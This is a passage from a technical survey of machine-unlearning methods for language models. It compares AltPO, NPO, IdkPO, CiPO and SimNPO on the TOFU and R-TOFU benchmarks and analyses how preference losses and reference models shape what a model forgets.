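On Llama-2-7B, AltPO's lead over NPO in forget quality is very small. With 300 questions, AltPO's p-value of 0.74 and NPO's 0.68 both correspond to a largest gap of about 0.06 between the cumulative distributions of the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios, and IdkPO's 0.37 corresponds to about 0.075. The scores also varied between seeds, by ±0.10 for AltPO and ±0.26 for IdkPO. On the 1% task, which has 40 questions, the seemingly large difference between 0.94 and 0.46 amounts to two or three questions.

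The written answers differ much more. Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. When asked about their occupations after AltPO, the model replied that her father was a famous actor and her mother "a dedicated military officer". After IdkPO, a model asked about another writer's father, a paramedic, wrote "hh alloof. hopefully." A third of IdkPO's answers failed on the 10% task, and since the judge accepts refusals, these must have been incoherent or inconsistent with the question. The paper gives two conflicting figures for NPO on that task, 0.20 and 0.52, but AltPO is well ahead of both.

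AltPO didn't have the highest forget utility on every task. On the 1% task, IdkPO had a perfect score, while AltPO scored 0.83 and varied by ±0.20 between seeds. On the 10% task, gradient ascent scored 0.97, although it had forgotten little and its model utility was only 0.35. Mekala and colleagues attribute AltPO's lost points mainly to small changes in people's names.

On the newer Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO's lead in forget quality is larger, but the score varied by ±0.31 between seeds, and the model failed the cleanness test. This failure is less serious than the p-value suggests, because the average probability of clean text was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the retrained model and 0.41 for NPO. The untouched model, which writes good answers, also failed (p = 9 × 10⁻⁴), so the test can evidently pick up differences in style unrelated to gibberish. IdkPO failed on the 1% task (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶)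 even though all its answers satisfied the judge and their average cleanness was 0.95. The classifier presumably scores a refusal differently from a sentence about a writer's life. The test therefore penalises polite refusals as well as nonsense, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the retrained model, but not if the aim is a chatbot that admits ignorance.

### What each half of the pair contributes

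Perturbed answers may imitate the retrained model well, but training on them alone was not enough when Mekala and colleagues tried it on the 10% task. Removing the original, rejected answer from AltPO's loss gave the forget quality of 2.5 × 10⁻¹² mentioned earlier. Plain next-token training on the perturbed answers gave 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The model that had forgotten nothing scored 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰.

These p-values are easier to compare as gaps. The untouched model's gap from the retrained one is about 0.39. Next-token training on perturbed answers reduces it to about 0.34 and AltPO without the rejected answer to about 0.30, while a pass requires about 0.11. So most of the difference remained, even though the models had learnt to write something else. Their answers were fluent, with forget utilities of 0.95 for AltPO without the rejected answer and 0.87 for next-token training. (Another table in the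 paper gives 0.98 and 0.97.)

This matches what Dorna and colleagues found for refusals, where adding the original answer as the rejected answer raised the forgetting score from 0.08 to 0.56. Whether the preferred answer is a refusal or a false answer, most of the forgetting comes from lowering the original answer's probability. The preferred answer mainly determines what the model writes after training.

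### Does the test favour perturbed answers?

AltPO's preferred answers resemble the false answers used to compute the truth ratio, so some of its lead could come from that similarity rather than from any loss of knowledge. This is an inference from the two formulas, and the AltPO experiments didn't isolate the effect.

The ablations suggest that raising the probability of false answers has only a limited effect on how closely the model matches the retrained model's truth ratios. Training on perturbed answers alone failed by a wide margin, though it did close some of the gap (roughly a quarter at most), so the effect may not be zero. On the 10% task, the method also has almost no lead over NPO in forget quality for this effect to explain.

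Measures that don't involve false answers are a better check. Yu and colleagues report three for Llama-3.2-3B on the 10% task: the probability of the original answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the original, and extraction strength, which is the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning.

| Model | Probability of original answer | Overlap | Extraction strength |
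|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Retrained | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

AltPO is closer than NPO to the retrained model in probability and extraction strength, and slightly closer in overlap. At least in this experiment, its advantage doesn't depend on the truth ratio.

The evidence that the truth ratio is a good measure has a different problem. Dorna and colleagues checked twelve measures on 60 models, half of which had been taught the forget-set facts in some form. The truth ratio separated the two halves best, scoring 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But a third of the models that counted as lacking the knowledge had been trained on false answers to the forget questions. Those models had never learnt the true answers, whereas an AltPO model learnt them first and the false ones later. The check therefore shows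 that the truth ratio can be used to identify a model that was never taught a fact, but not whether it can be used to tell a model that has lost the fact from one that has learnt to prefer a different answer.

### Later comparisons

Later experiments don't rank AltPO and NPO consistently. Qin and colleagues reran AltPO on TOFU and report forget qualities of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.58 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks for the best of five seeds. NPO with a retain loss averaged 0.71, 0.74 and 0.45 over five seeds. AltPO therefore scored slightly lower on the 5% task, even though its best run was compared with NPO's average. Qin and colleagues also show AltPO answers that still contain the forgotten fact. When asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the model changed her name to Hsiao-Yuan but still gave English as her usual language. They chose these examples to promote their own method, so the examples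 show that such leaks occur but not how often.

Yu and colleagues combine forgetting and utility into a single score. On the 10% task with Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO came first of ten methods with 0.663, marginally ahead of their own method, and NPO scored 0.615. With Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family, AltPO scored 0.480 and NPO only 0.273. However, NPO had barely started to forget on Qwen3-4B, where the original answers still had a probability of 0.81. Gradient ascent, which normally forgets too much, had also barely started, so the training settings were probably too weak for both.

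The later papers agree more about AltPO's effect on utility. In the original comparison, Llama-2-7B's utility was 0.62 both before and after unlearning with AltPO. Qin and colleagues found that it fell from 0.62 to between 0.54 and 0.56. Yu and colleagues found drops from 0.67 to 0.62 on the Llama model and from 0.41 to 0.37 on Qwen3-4B, where AltPO had the lowest utility of all ten methods. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a utility of 0.54 for AltPO on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.58 for IdkPO, 0.59 for NPO and 0.61 before unlearning. All three groups were testing AltPO as a rival to their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did, but they all found a loss of utility.

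The comparison by Dorna and colleagues is particularly informative because its two lead authors also led the work on AltPO. They gave each method 27 tuning trials on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, and scored forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one under membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data.

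| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If privacy is left out, AltPO scores higher than both alternatives. But it also scores higher than the retrained model, which shows that this ranking gives too much weight to forgetting. A model that assigns the forgotten answers a far lower probability than a retrained model would is as easy to detect as one that still remembers them, and all three methods have the same very poor privacy score. When privacy is included, the three methods score almost the same, far below SimNPO, a variant of NPO that leads with 0.53.

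The tuning procedure probably explains much of this. Dorna and colleagues chose settings based only on forgetting and utility, because calculating the privacy score requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. Choi and colleagues, who use the same evaluation protocol, report a privacy score of 0.87 for NPO on the same model and task.

The utility column also weakens the main argument for perturbed answers. Utility in this benchmark includes a classifier's rating of whether answers about the forgotten writers are gibberish, and NPO scored 0.99, so its answers must have been almost as clean as the untouched model's. NPO produced a great deal of nonsense in the original AltPO comparison, but the settings there were chosen without regard to the quality of the text about forgotten people. Here clean text counted in the choice of settings, and the result shows that training without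 a preferred answer doesn't have to produce nonsense. AltPO may still have an advantage in whether answers fit the question, which the classifier doesn't check.

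## How are the preferred and rejected answers made?

To use AltPO on TOFU's 10% task, a developer needs false answers to 400 questions. Each should resemble an answer from a model without the knowledge, and should contain none of the facts that the training is meant to remove. Researchers first replaced the original text one word at a time and later had language models write whole answers.

### Replacing single words

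Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They had two objections to gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of "Harry" in a character's line "Hello. My name is Harry" would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" without affecting its knowledge of the books. Lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would make "Hermione" the most probable next word. They instead wanted to replace every token with the one that a model trained without the books would have predicted.

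They estimated these replacements by combining two techniques. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books. If a token's raw score rises in this reinforced copy, the token is probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered its score:

new score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score), with α = 5.

Suppose "Ron" has a score of 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced one, while "Sarah" has 8 in both. Their new scores are 5 and 8, so "Sarah" becomes the replacement. The method works poorly where the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1, because further training hardly changes the scores.

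The other technique used a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books. GPT-4 picked these out and suggested generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. Eldan and Russinovich put the substitutes into the text, ran the original model on the altered text and recorded the tokens it predicted. They corrected these predictions with the reinforced copy, then trained the model to make the corrected predictions when given the original text.

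After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to 0.00, and the model completed a sentence about Harry's best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. However, the model still supplied "Mudblood" as the insult for people with non-magical parents, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to the paper, argues that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than reported.

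Both techniques contributed. The method failed on basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends, when it used only the reinforced copy. Using only the dictionary could reach the same familiarity score, but it reduced general ability more, with a HellaSwag score of 0.54.

Replacing words one by one can also produce contradictions. If the text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the input keeps the first "Harry" and the training target for the second becomes "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way wrote inconsistent text. They reduced the problem by leaving repeated dictionary terms out of the loss within each block of 512 tokens and by lowering the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

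*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses no dictionary or second model. It subtracts a constant, γ, from the raw score of each token in the text to be forgotten, converts the scores back to probabilities, and trains the model to reproduce them. The subtraction divides the token's odds by e^γ. For a memorised token with a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the target probability is 0.49 with γ = 3 and about 0.0009 with γ = 10. The other tokens keep their relative odds, so the model's second choice becomes the most probable if γ is large enough.

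These targets stay fixed throughout training, which gives the model a definite point to converge to that gradient ascent and NPO lack. In a test on a model with 125 million parameters, γ = 10 reduced a measure of memorised text from 0.20 to 0.02. A score for the quality of generated text fell from 0.72 to 0.45, whereas NPO reduced it to 0.03 and produced slightly less forgetting. A variant that trains only on nouns and named entities gave an even better trade-off. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a later token-level method for copyrighted text, changes the probabilities of selected tokens so that a model can't reproduce a passage word for word but retains its meaning, which would not be enough for someone who wants a fact removed.

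All these methods change what the model predicts after the true beginning of a text, which limits how well they can replace a fact. For example, if a sentence says that somebody's father is a civil engineer, training teaches the model to write something other than "civil" and then, with "civil" still in the input, something other than "engineer". The model is never trained on a complete sentence in which the father has a different job.

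### The AltPO recipe

Mekala and colleagues avoid this by having a language model rewrite the whole answer. They normally use the model that is to be trained to forget, because they hypothesise that it and the retrained model would produce similar answers. The prompt consists of the question, the original answer and an instruction to write another version "with some alternate plausible facts that change answer details". They left out worked examples because these biased the answers.

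The model generates each perturbed answer by sampling one token at a time. The sampling temperature controls how random the choices are. At 1.0, the value used here, each token is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. Lower temperatures make the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, and at zero the model would generate the same answer every time.

Mekala and colleagues draw five perturbed answers per question and pair each with the original answer. The 400 questions in the 10% task become 2,000 pairs, which they shuffle. They make two passes instead of ten to keep the amount of training equal, so the model still trains against each original answer ten times but towards each perturbed answer only twice. Writing the 2,000 perturbed answers takes extra work.

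One of their examples is the question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents.

| Answer | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Original | civil engineer | unemployed |
| Perturbed 1 | florist | renowned chef |
| Perturbed 2 | renowned chef | leading scientist |
| Perturbed 3 | renowned chef | leading scientist |
| Perturbed 4 | dentist | financial advisor |
| Perturbed 5 | renowned audiologist | veterinarian |

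These are plausible answers in the style of the original, and none repeats the true occupations. The second and third are identical, so the question has four different perturbed answers and one of them counts twice. This repetition is unlikely unless the model strongly favours that sentence. A sentence with a probability of 1% would appear at least twice in five draws about 0.1% of the time, and one with a probability of 10% about 8% of the time. Fine-tuning on TOFU may have left the model with a narrow range of guesses, although a single example can't establish that.

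### When the true facts leak into the false answer

The prompt used to generate the perturbed answer includes the original answer, and the model has also memorised the other 19 answers about the same writer. Facts from either source can end up in the perturbed answer. When this happens, training raises the probability of a sentence containing a fact that the model is supposed to forget.

The other example that Mekala and colleagues print shows signs of this. The question is how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work. Three of the five perturbed answers mention a painter and an author. A fourth gives the father a knowledge of literature and the mother an "artistic vision", which looks like the same two professions with the parents swapped. Hsiao's parents, by contrast, have seven different occupations across four distinct answers.

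The repetition could mean that the model was copying the true professions. The model might also just tend to guess these professions, but a retrained model guessed differently. When *GUARD* (2025) asked a retrained model a related question, it answered that Majumdar's parents were a marine biologist and a psychiatrist. Maini and colleagues fixed the parents' professions for each writer, so these are among the facts to forget. Mekala and colleagues don't print the original answer to this question, so the leak is likely but unconfirmed.

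The fifth perturbed answer is a clearer case. It doesn't mention the parents' jobs but describes Majumdar as born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and writing in the "traditional romance genre". *GUARD* prints the original answer to another question about him, which refers to his background in Bangladesh and his contemporary romance novels. The perturbed answer repeats his country and, more or less, his genre. Training therefore raises the probability of one answer containing these facts while lowering the probability of another. Comparing each perturbed answer with the original answer to the same question could miss this, because the leaked facts can come from a different question.

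### Using a model that never saw the forget set

A possible remedy is to have another model write the false answers. Mekala and colleagues tried this with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on TOFU, and called the result AltPO-base.

| Generator of perturbed answers | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model about to forget | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
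| Base Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Forget quality is almost the same, with both values corresponding to a largest gap of about 0.06 from the retrained model. Forget utility, the share of sensible answers about the forgotten writers, improves by no more than AltPO usually varies between random seeds. A developer can therefore use an outside generator with no measurable loss. The result also suggests that leakage did little harm to forget quality in the standard version. The leaks may still have done harm, because forget quality could miss a fact that the model can state in other words.

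An outside model also doesn't prevent every leak, because AltPO's standard prompt contains the original answer and any model given that prompt can copy from it. But an outside model can't add facts from the other questions about the same writer, as the answer about Dhaka did.

A suitable generator is easy to find on TOFU, because any model that wasn't trained on the benchmark will do. Mekala and colleagues suggest using another language model or a checkpoint of the same model from before the forget set was added. But if the information to be forgotten is about a real person who appears all over the web, most large models have probably seen it too. An earlier checkpoint helps only if that person's data was added late in training.

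A request to forget a real person may also come without any answers to reject. The RWKU benchmark, which concerns famous people, supplies no forget set. According to Mekala and colleagues, its DPO method has the model write what it knows about the person and then an alternative, which become the rejected and preferred answers respectively. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from only a name. Their system, MAGE, questions the model about the person, arranges the recovered memories in a weighted graph and writes training examples from it. On TOFU and RWKU, these examples worked about as well as ones made using outside reference material. With such methods, a memory that the model doesn't produce when prompted never becomes a rejected answer.

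### How many false answers?

A model trained on only one perturbed answer per question may learn that answer as firmly as it knew the original, and would then state an invented fact to users with confidence. Mekala and colleagues therefore varied the number of perturbed answers on the 10% task. They also measured self-confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answers about the forgotten writers. The table adds the largest gap from the retrained model implied by each forget quality, calculated with the approximation given earlier.

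| Model | Perturbed answers per question | Forget quality | Implied gap | Model utility | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| AltPO | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| AltPO | 5 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| AltPO | 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| NPO | – | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
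| Retrained | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Five perturbed answers gave the best forget quality, but all four versions passed and their gaps differ by only a few hundredths. A single perturbed answer produces most of the forgetting, reducing the gap from 0.39 to 0.11.

Using five perturbed answers instead of one helped more in a second comparison, which used the version of AltPO that keeps the gradient weight at 1. Forget quality rose from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.14, and the gap shrank from about 0.20 to 0.09. However, only about half of the five-answer model's replies about the forgotten writers made sense, compared with 90% for the one-answer model, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model.

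The drop from 0.74 to 0.25 with ten perturbed answers may be due more to the training schedule than to the answers. Mekala and colleagues keep the total amount of training constant, and under that rule a run with ten perturbed answers would get only one pass through the data. They also raise the learning rate gradually over the first pass. If they did so here too, the run with ten answers ended just as the learning rate reached its full value, while the run with five continued for another pass.

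Self-confidence falls steadily as the number of perturbed answers rises. Mekala and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a developer could use the low probabilities to filter out invented answers. NPO's self-confidence is lower still, but often because its answers are nonsense. Lower confidence is a drawback, however, if the aim is to match the retrained model, which is quite confident in its guesses (0.89). AltPO with one perturbed answer comes closest to that level, and with ten it is much less confident. Someone who compared the model's confidence in its answers about many people might be able to tell which of them it had been made to forget. Several false answers also contradict one another, which may cause separate harm.

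### False reasoning as well as false answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a fact can remain there after it has disappeared from the answer. *CiPO* tested a method that replaces the final answers in the forget set with refusals but leaves the reasoning unchanged. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 5% of questions about real people correctly. But its reasoning still scored 0.64 for leakage, down from 0.79 before unlearning, on a scale where 1 means the fact is plainly there.

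The paper's own method, counterfactual unlearning through iterative preference optimisation, builds a preferred answer that includes its own reasoning. The model that will be trained to forget writes the answer first, then the reasoning. The prompt for the answer includes the question and the original answer, and asks for a plausible but wrong answer that is no longer than the original, changes all its facts and doesn't hint at it. AltPO's prompt requires only "some" facts to change.

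The model then gets a second prompt that presents the false answer as the "True Answer", with instructions to write a short, confident chain of thought leading to it. In one example, the question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original answer is Wei-Jun Chen and the false one is Shun-Lin Kao. In the new reasoning, the model "remembers" Kao's birthplace, names two of his books and claims to double-check the details. The prompt forbids mentioning the answer in the reasoning, but Kao's name appears there several times, so the model doesn't follow these instructions reliably.

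The rejected answers come from the model too, and they change during training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write one false answer, with reasoning, for each question in the forget set. These stay fixed as the preferred answers.
2. Warm up the model with ordinary next-token training on the preferred answers, plus a retain loss.
3. Put every forget question to the current model and record its reasoning and answer. These become the rejected answers for this round.
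4. Train on the new pairs with a preference loss, while continuing the next-token training and the retain loss. All three have equal weight.
5. Return to step 3 for the next round.

The preference loss is related to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. Without the warm-up, the researchers found that the margins stayed small and the updates had little effect, which they attributed to the similarity between the false and original texts. The length of the warm-up is unclear. The paper lists five passes of training and a warm-up of three or five passes, but if the five passes of training included the warm-up, the longer warm-up would leave none for preference training.

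### Why the rejected answer should change

AltPO uses the same original answer as the rejected one throughout training. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a weakness of lowering the probability of particular answers, which it calls the squeezing effect. The lost probability tends to go to other answers to which the model already gave high probability, many of which are rewordings of the one being removed.

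In an example from *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), a model described the fictitious geologist Hina Ameen as a faculty member in the University of Karachi's geology department before unlearning. After training with SimNPO, it left out the university's name but kept most of the fact, stating that she held a teaching position at "a prestigious university where she leads a department of Geology".

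Drawing a new rejected answer each round addresses this problem because, if the model switches to a rewording, that rewording becomes the next rejected answer. However, the model must then write a full chain of thought for every forget question in every round.

However, the procedure doesn't check whether the new rejected answer contains the fact to be forgotten. Once the model has learnt to reply with the false answer, it may generate a rejected answer identical to the preferred one. The two then cancel out, and the preference loss has no effect. If the model instead generates some other harmless answer, training makes that answer less likely for no good reason.

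### Results on invented and real people

*CiPO* first tests the method on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with a chain of thought added to each answer. The benchmark's published model was badly damaged and solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, so the researchers trained a replacement from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table gives their results for the 10% task. The two forgetting scores run from 0 to 1 and rise as answers or reasoning become less like the original. ReasonedIDK trains a model to produce reasoning that ends in a refusal, and R²MU scrambles the model's internal representations of the reasoning to be forgotten.

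| Method | Model utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| ReasonedIDK | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| R²MU | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

CiPO forgets more than NPO and ReasonedIDK and keeps more utility. R²MU removes more from the reasoning on this task, but CiPO removes more on the 1% and 5% tasks. The paper gives no scores for a retrained model, so we can't tell how much forgetting would be right. Two answers to the same question share many words even when their facts differ, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

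The zeros on GSM8K raise a further doubt about which model some methods started from. NPO and all three refusal methods scored 0 there and between 0.23 and 0.24 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for every size of forget set. The damaged public model had scored 0 and 0.24. According to the paper, all later experiments use the replacement model. If so, four different methods ruined it to almost the same degree, even when they had only 40 questions to forget. Those methods could also have been started from the public model by mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison with R²MU, which preserved the model's mathematical ability, is more informative.

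The experiment with questions about real people does not use the damaged model. The researchers took questions about public figures, such as when Daniel Defoe was born, and kept 260 that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered correctly twice. Half became the forget set and half the retain set. They repeated the test with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A language model judged the answers and the reasoning.

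| Model | Method | Correct on forget set | Leakage in reasoning | Correct on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| | ReasonedIDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | R²MU | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| | CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| | ReasonedIDK | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| | R²MU | 0.25 | – | 0.26 |
| | CiPO | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

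(The dash means that the model had stopped producing reasoning.)

CiPO best balances forgetting with keeping other knowledge on both models. On the Qwen model, the other two methods forget more only by losing most or all of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. But CiPO still leaves about a third of the forget questions answered correctly, and it reduces leakage in the reasoning by only a little under half. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which describes "completely removing knowledge" from both the reasoning and the answers.

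The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using R-TOFU's 1% task. After the warm-up alone, the model kept high utility but had forgotten almost nothing. Mekala and colleagues similarly found that, for AltPO, training on false answers without rejecting the original ones failed badly. Removing the preference loss reduced forgetting the most. Skipping the warm-up reduced both utility and forgetting in the answers, as did dropping the next-token loss on the false answers during the later rounds.

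Keeping the rejected answers fixed also made forgetting substantially worse. This is the most direct evidence for drawing new ones each round, although it comes from a task with only two invented writers. *CiPO* doesn't test an outside generator for the false answers, so it has the same risk of leakage as AltPO's standard recipe. There are more opportunities for leakage here because the model writes a whole chain of thought about a person whose details it still remembers.

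## What does the reference model do, and can it be left out?

NPO, IdkPO and AltPO all use a reference model, but CiPO's preference loss does not. In the derivation of DPO, the reference model comes from a KL penalty, but with forgetting pairs that penalty no longer sets a stopping point. Rearranging the margin shows more clearly what the reference model still does.

### A fixed offset for each pair

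The margin is the log-ratio of the perturbed answer minus that of the original answer. Grouping its four terms by model instead of by answer gives

margin = lead + c,

lead = log P(perturbed) − log P(original),

c = log P_ref(original) − log P_ref(perturbed).

The lead is how far the perturbed answer is currently ahead of the original one, and it is negative while the original is more probable. The offset c is how far ahead the original answer was before unlearning. The reference model is frozen, so c is a constant for each pair and its gradient is zero. For a single pair, the reference model therefore has no effect on the direction of the gradient. It only changes the gradient weight:

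w = 2σ(−β × (lead + c)).

Each update adds up the gradients of many pairs, so changing their weights can still change the direction of the total.

In the worked example, the original answer started at −5 and the perturbed answer at −45, so c is 40. The table compares the weight when c = 40 with the weight when c = 0, both at β = 0.1.

| Original answer | Perturbed answer | Lead | Weight with reference | Weight without reference |
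|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −45 | −40 | 1 | 1.96 |
| −15 | −35 | −20 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| −25 | −25 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| −35 | −15 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.24 |

When the log-probability is −15 for the original answer and −35 for the perturbed one, the original is still 20 nats higher, and the weight is 0.24 with the reference model and 1.76 without it. Without the reference model, the weight falls to 0.24 only when the perturbed answer is 20 nats higher than the original.

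The offset also differs from pair to pair. Suppose another pair starts with the original answer at −5 and the perturbed one at −10, so that c is 5, and training moves them to −20 and −5. The margin is 20 and the weight 0.24, as in the first pair, so DPO has slowed down equally on both, even though the perturbed answer is 15 nats ahead in this pair and 20 nats behind in the first.

### A falling loss with the wrong answer still ahead

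The same thing happens in ordinary preference training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that the preferred answer becomes at least as probable as the rejected one only when a pair's DPO loss falls to −log σ(β × c) or below. With c = 40 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall by 97%, from 0.69 at the start to 0.018, before the ranking changes. On the scale of the AltPO loss, which includes a factor of 2/β, that is a fall from 13.9 to 0.36.

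Chen and colleagues then measured how often published chat models give the preferred answer the higher probability. On most of the common preference datasets, most models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. Two models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, scored 42% on one of them, although perfect optimisation of the DPO loss would have given about 99%. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO themselves, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model originally ranked wrongly.

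In a forgetting task, nearly every pair starts out ranked wrongly, because the model has memorised the rejected answer. The 10% figure doesn't carry over directly, though. Developers stop ordinary preference training before the model overfits, and Chen and colleagues saw rankings improve substantially only long after that point. In forgetting, the training pairs themselves are what matter, so training can continue for longer. Not every ranking has to change either, since a retrained model will sometimes assign a higher probability to the true answer than to a particular false one.

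Chen and colleagues also multiplied the offset by a number between 0 and 2, where 0 removes the reference model and 1 is ordinary DPO. They compared the share of correctly ranked pairs with the quality of the model's own answers, as judged by GPT-4. Both measures rose while the model was close to its starting weights, but as it moved further away, the rankings kept improving while the answers got worse. A large multiplier kept the model close enough for both to improve, so the offset that stops DPO from correcting rankings also limits the decline in answer quality.

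### Preference training without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model altogether. After DPO training, they had found that in almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin, the preferred answer still had the lower average log-probability per token. Their loss, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), compares these averages directly:

L = −log σ(β × [average log P(preferred) − average log P(rejected)] − γ).

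The target margin γ is optional. With γ above 0, the weight stays high until the preferred answer is ahead by a set amount.

Dividing by length is necessary because a long answer has a low total log-probability even if each token is likely. At −0.5 nats per token, a 10-token answer totals −5 and a 60-token answer totals −30. DPO avoids most of this problem because length affects the log-probabilities of both models, so its effect largely cancels in the log-ratio. Without a reference model, this cancellation is lost, and when the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate its probability to compensate.

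Meng and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After an adjustment for length, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons and DPO won 15.1%. Without the division by length, SimPO won 11.9% and produced long, repetitive text. With the division kept but γ set to 0, it won 16.8%.

### The charge of reference model bias

NPO has no preferred answer, but its reference term works in the same way. Its weight, 2σ(β × log-ratio), depends on how far the original answer has fallen from its starting probability. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem reference model bias in *Simplicity Prevails* (NeurIPS 2025). Some answers need to fall much further than others. They argue that because NPO measures each fall from that answer's own starting point, it trains too much on answers the model barely knew and too little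 on the ones it knew well.

Suppose a memorised answer starts with a log-probability of −5 nats, another answer of equal length starts at −30, and β is 0.1. NPO gives both a weight of 1 on the first update. Once each has fallen by 20 nats, both have a weight of 0.24, even though the memorised answer, now at −25, is still more probable than the other was before training. When the memorised answer reaches −30, its weight is 0.15, whereas the other answer had a weight of 1 at that probability.

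To test this, Fan and colleagues split the 200 questions of TOFU's 5% task into two halves and fine-tuned a model on the retain set and one of the halves. They then tried to make it forget both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had learnt and 0.47 on the other. Their own method, SimNPO, scored 0.70 on both and kept more utility (0.57, against 0.49 for NPO). This shows that NPO can leave well-memorised facts in place. But the contrast was extreme, because the model had never seen the facts in the "weakly memorised" half. In the standard TOFU task, the model has learnt all the answers about equally well, with an average probability of 0.99, so this kind of bias can have much less effect.

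Fan and colleagues similarly claim that NPO forgets short answers less well. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half, and both pass easily. With 100 questions in each half, these p-values correspond to largest gaps from the retrained model of about 0.11 and 0.09. The gaps differ by only two questions, which is weak evidence for the claim.

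They also object that NPO behaves like gradient ascent at the start of training, when every weight is 1. In their experiments, most weights stayed close to 1 during the first pass through the data, and NPO lost more utility in the early passes than SimNPO did.

### SimNPO

The obvious remedy is to delete the reference model from NPO's weight,

w = 2P^β ÷ (P^β + P_ref^β).

Setting P_ref to 0 gives every example a weight of 2 at every step, though Fan and colleagues state the constant as 1. Any constant weight turns NPO back into gradient ascent.

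If P_ref is set to 1 instead, the weight still falls as the answer becomes less likely, but it also depends on the answer's length. At an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token and β = 0.1, a 10-token answer would have a weight of 0.76 and a 60-token answer a weight of 0.09, even though the model knows both equally well.

Simple negative preference optimisation (SimNPO) therefore borrows the per-token average from SimPO. If p is the typical probability per token, P^(1/length), the loss is

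L = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log p − γ).

With γ = 0, this becomes (2/β) × log(1 + p^β), and its gradient is

gradient of L = w × (1 ÷ length) × gradient of log P(original),

w = 2p^β ÷ (1 + p^β).

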